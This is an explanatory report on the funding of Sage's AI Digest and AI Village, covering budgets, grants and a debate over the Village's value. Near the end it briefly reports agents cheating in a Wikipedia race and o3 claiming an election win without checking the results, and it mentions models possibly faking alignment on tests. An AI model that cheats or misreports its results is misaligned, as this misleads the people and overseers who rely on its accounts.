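Sage's spending tripled from $230,053 in 2023 to $698,647 in 2024, the year it began hiring for both teams. Siviq gives its 2024 revenue as $1,506,449. Disclosed grants for that year total $1,117,275, so about $389,000, or a quarter of the revenue, came from other sources. Siviq's balances are less reliable, because it lists net assets of $807,802 at the end of 2024, which is exactly that year's surplus, but Sage should also have had about $268,000 left over from 2023.

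### The 2025 appeal

At the end of May 2025, Sage had enough money to last until about February 2026, and it wanted to always keep at least a year's worth. Binksmith led the fundraising. AI Digest's fundraising page listed three possible budgets for the twelve months from that May.

The smallest, $0.8 million, would keep AI Digest at its current size. It would cover Miller, Tekofsky and three-quarters of Binksmith's time, along with $50,000 for running AI models and $10,000 for marketing. With that funding, the team expected to publish a new explainer or demo every six to eight weeks.

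With $1.5 million, Sage would hire two more researchers or engineers and put out a major release once or twice a month. With $2.3 million, it would also hire a third researcher or engineer and someone to work on outreach and partnerships. The largest budget would pay for a team that could explain events during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI speeds up its own development. Sage wanted to be a central source of information if that happened, and planned to try automating parts of its own work. It warned that growing so fast would be hard because it had trouble hiring in 2024.

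None of these budgets covered running the Village around the clock. Sage estimated that this would cost another $500,000 a year, unless the companies that make the models gave it free credits.

Sage strongly preferred the $1.5 million budget to the smallest one. Its contact at Open Philanthropy had tentatively suggested a grant that would cover the smallest budget or fall $100,000 to $200,000 short of it. Sage therefore estimated that it still needed up to $80,000 for the smallest budget and $580,000 to $780,000 for the middle one. Those estimates appear to count $120,000 from the Foresight Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

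### What came in

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It also makes "speculation grants", which are advances paid before a main funding round. Sage received a $10,000 advance in 2024 but nothing in the main round. In 2025 it received a $20,000 advance and further funding in the main round. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $170,000 for Sage, including the advance.

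All of that came from the three evaluators on the fund's "Freedom" track. The other nine recommended nothing for Sage, as did a simulated evaluator based on the average of all twelve. The fund designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so the grant reflects strong support from a few evaluators.

Manifund gives people called regrantors a budget to distribute as grants. Its *Where regrantors give* shows that four of them gave AI Digest about $97,000, the sixth-largest total for any project in that year's programme. Joel Becker gave about $72,000 of it in four grants, Austin Chen and Thomas Larsen gave $10,000 each, and Neel Nanda gave $5,000. Nanda called his grant a token, because Sage's budgets were large enough that he would want to understand its finances better before giving more.

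| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Not stated | Forecasting pilot | Paid |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $550,000 | Forecasting tools | Awarded |
| May 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $550,000 | AI Digest | Awarded |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $7,275 | Questions about AI in 2025 | Awarded as a contract |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $10,000 | Speculation grant | Paid |
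| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $170,000 | General support | $20,000 paid in advance, the rest recommended |
| 2025 | Foresight Institute | $100,000 | AI Village | Expected in June; Sage later listed it as received |
| Mid-2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | $100,000 | AI Village | Pledged |
| June to December 2025 | Four Manifund regrantors | About $97,000 | AI Digest, including the Village | Paid |
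| About December 2025 | Erik Jenner | $25,000 | AI Digest, including the Village | Paid |

The 2025 entries total about $492,000. At the rate of the smallest budget, that would fund Sage for a little over seven months, from February 2026 to about September. But AI Digest was still publishing in November 2026, the Village had grown a great deal, and Sage was offering its own research grants, so it has probably had other funding or free model credits. Public sources don't make clear whether Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, renewed its support, or who gave money in 2026.

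### Whether the Village deserves more

Kokotajlo thought the Village should get far more than this. In *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), he guessed that AI safety funders should spend about $4 million a year on it, though he admitted he was a bit biased because he had proposed the Village. He explained in the comments that this figure was for a field that spends around $100 million a year. He said he would probably stop giving his own money once the Village had $400,000 a year for computing, which he estimated would keep it running continuously.

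Kokotajlo argued that the Village shows progress in a way that test scores can't. He compared it to a series of pictures that successive versions of the image generator Midjourney made from the same prompt. In most tests of AI, someone has already broken the work into clear tasks, but the Village's agents have to do that themselves. They can also ask people for help, as they could in real life. He hoped the Village would reveal abilities and habits that nobody had thought to test for, and that stories about the agents would spread widely and teach the public what AI can do.

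One reader replied that $4 million was a lot for what was basically a good test of capabilities, and that they would rather fund tests of alignment. Kokotajlo answered that the reader's suggested tests don't help with the hardest problem, because a model that has memorised the rules may pass them all and researchers still won't know whether it is trustworthy or faking.

Another reader worried that AI companies would use the Village to improve their models. The reader considered tests of AI's abilities harmful by default, because companies can train their models to score well on them. Kokotajlo called this his main concern. But he was betting that the public would make better decisions if it knew more, and he asked whether he should be trying to suppress information about AI's abilities instead. The reader replied that giving companies a test they can run repeatedly helps them, while sharing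 what they already know does not. Kokotajlo accepted the distinction.

It's unclear how much this objection applies to the Village. A company would struggle to repeat a months-long public run with changing goals and real people involved. But it could build a private version, and the Village's failures show which skills to work on.

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, objected to the whole plan. He said 4% of alignment spending was clearly too much and that AI already had enough hype. He thought funders should pay for campaigning directly if the aim was to slow AI down, and suggested asking campaigners how much they would pay for a fun demo of AI agents. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't feel strongly about the $4 million, but expected to learn about as much from the Village over the next few years as from METR.

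That comparison didn't persuade Alfour, who later argued that the Village and METR are both bad on their own terms. If testers fail to get the best out of a model, people will wrongly conclude that it's safe, and if they succeed, they are publicly working out how to make AI more capable. This is a problem, but testers can reduce the first risk by explaining how hard they tried and what they might have missed.

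The first risk is probably the bigger one for the Village. In a later reply in the comments on *My pitch for the AI Village*, someone who appears to be Kokotajlo worried that the Village makes AI look weaker than it is, because the agents get in each other's way and the software may not suit the models. Sage's informal trial of different software somewhat eases the concern about software, but it covered only one model.

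Other readers worried about the impression the agents make. One thought that people who saw them fail would decide AI agents were useless and therefore harmless. Another had enjoyed the Village for months but came to think it was too lovable to serve as a warning. When a reader asked for less cute goals, a member of Sage's team answered that the agents really had been mostly cooperative and clumsy. Sage had also seen them cheat in a race through Wikipedia, and o3 had claimed to have won a leadership election without checking the results.

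The same reader suggested telling the agents to make as much money as possible. Sage liked the idea and had considered it for the first goal, but the agents had no bank accounts. Gemini had tweeted its own Twitter password the day before, and Sage expected the agents to leak the details of any bank account it gave them.

Some doubted that the agents' successes were a fair test, because people in the AI safety community kept helping them. Lighthaven, a conference venue popular with that community, turned down the agents' request to hold their story event there, partly because it would have felt less real than an event at an ordinary venue. Sage's team mostly agreed, and was already testing the Village with its public chat turned off. But the team thought an agent that worked out for itself whom to ask for help would be showing a useful skill.

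Becker, the largest of the Manifund donors, supported the Village for its scientific value. In his comments on AI Digest's fundraising page, he asked Sage to put his money towards the Village and said he was less excited about the rest of the site. He thought other funders, and perhaps Sage itself, were not ambitious enough because they saw the Village mainly as a way to communicate with the public.

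He also thought the Village wasn't yet doing science well. He found it strange that AI models got near-perfect scores on hard technical tests but couldn't carry out basic experiments, and he wanted to know why. He couldn't learn this from the Village, because he didn't know how good its set-up was and "the effective sample size is tiny". When an agent fails at a goal it has tried only once, nobody can tell whether it would usually fail. Sage could repeat the same goal many times, but Becker saw its limited staff time as one obstacle to doing more.

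Jenner agreed that the Village had scientific promise. He thought people who had followed it closely probably already had a good sense of how the models' personalities differ, and that the challenge was to turn this into something others could use. Sage has since let researchers apply for the transcripts, which should help, though the samples are still small. Becker gave the Village the last $31,700 of his Manifund budget in December 2025, and wrote that he was disappointed so few others shared his view of it.
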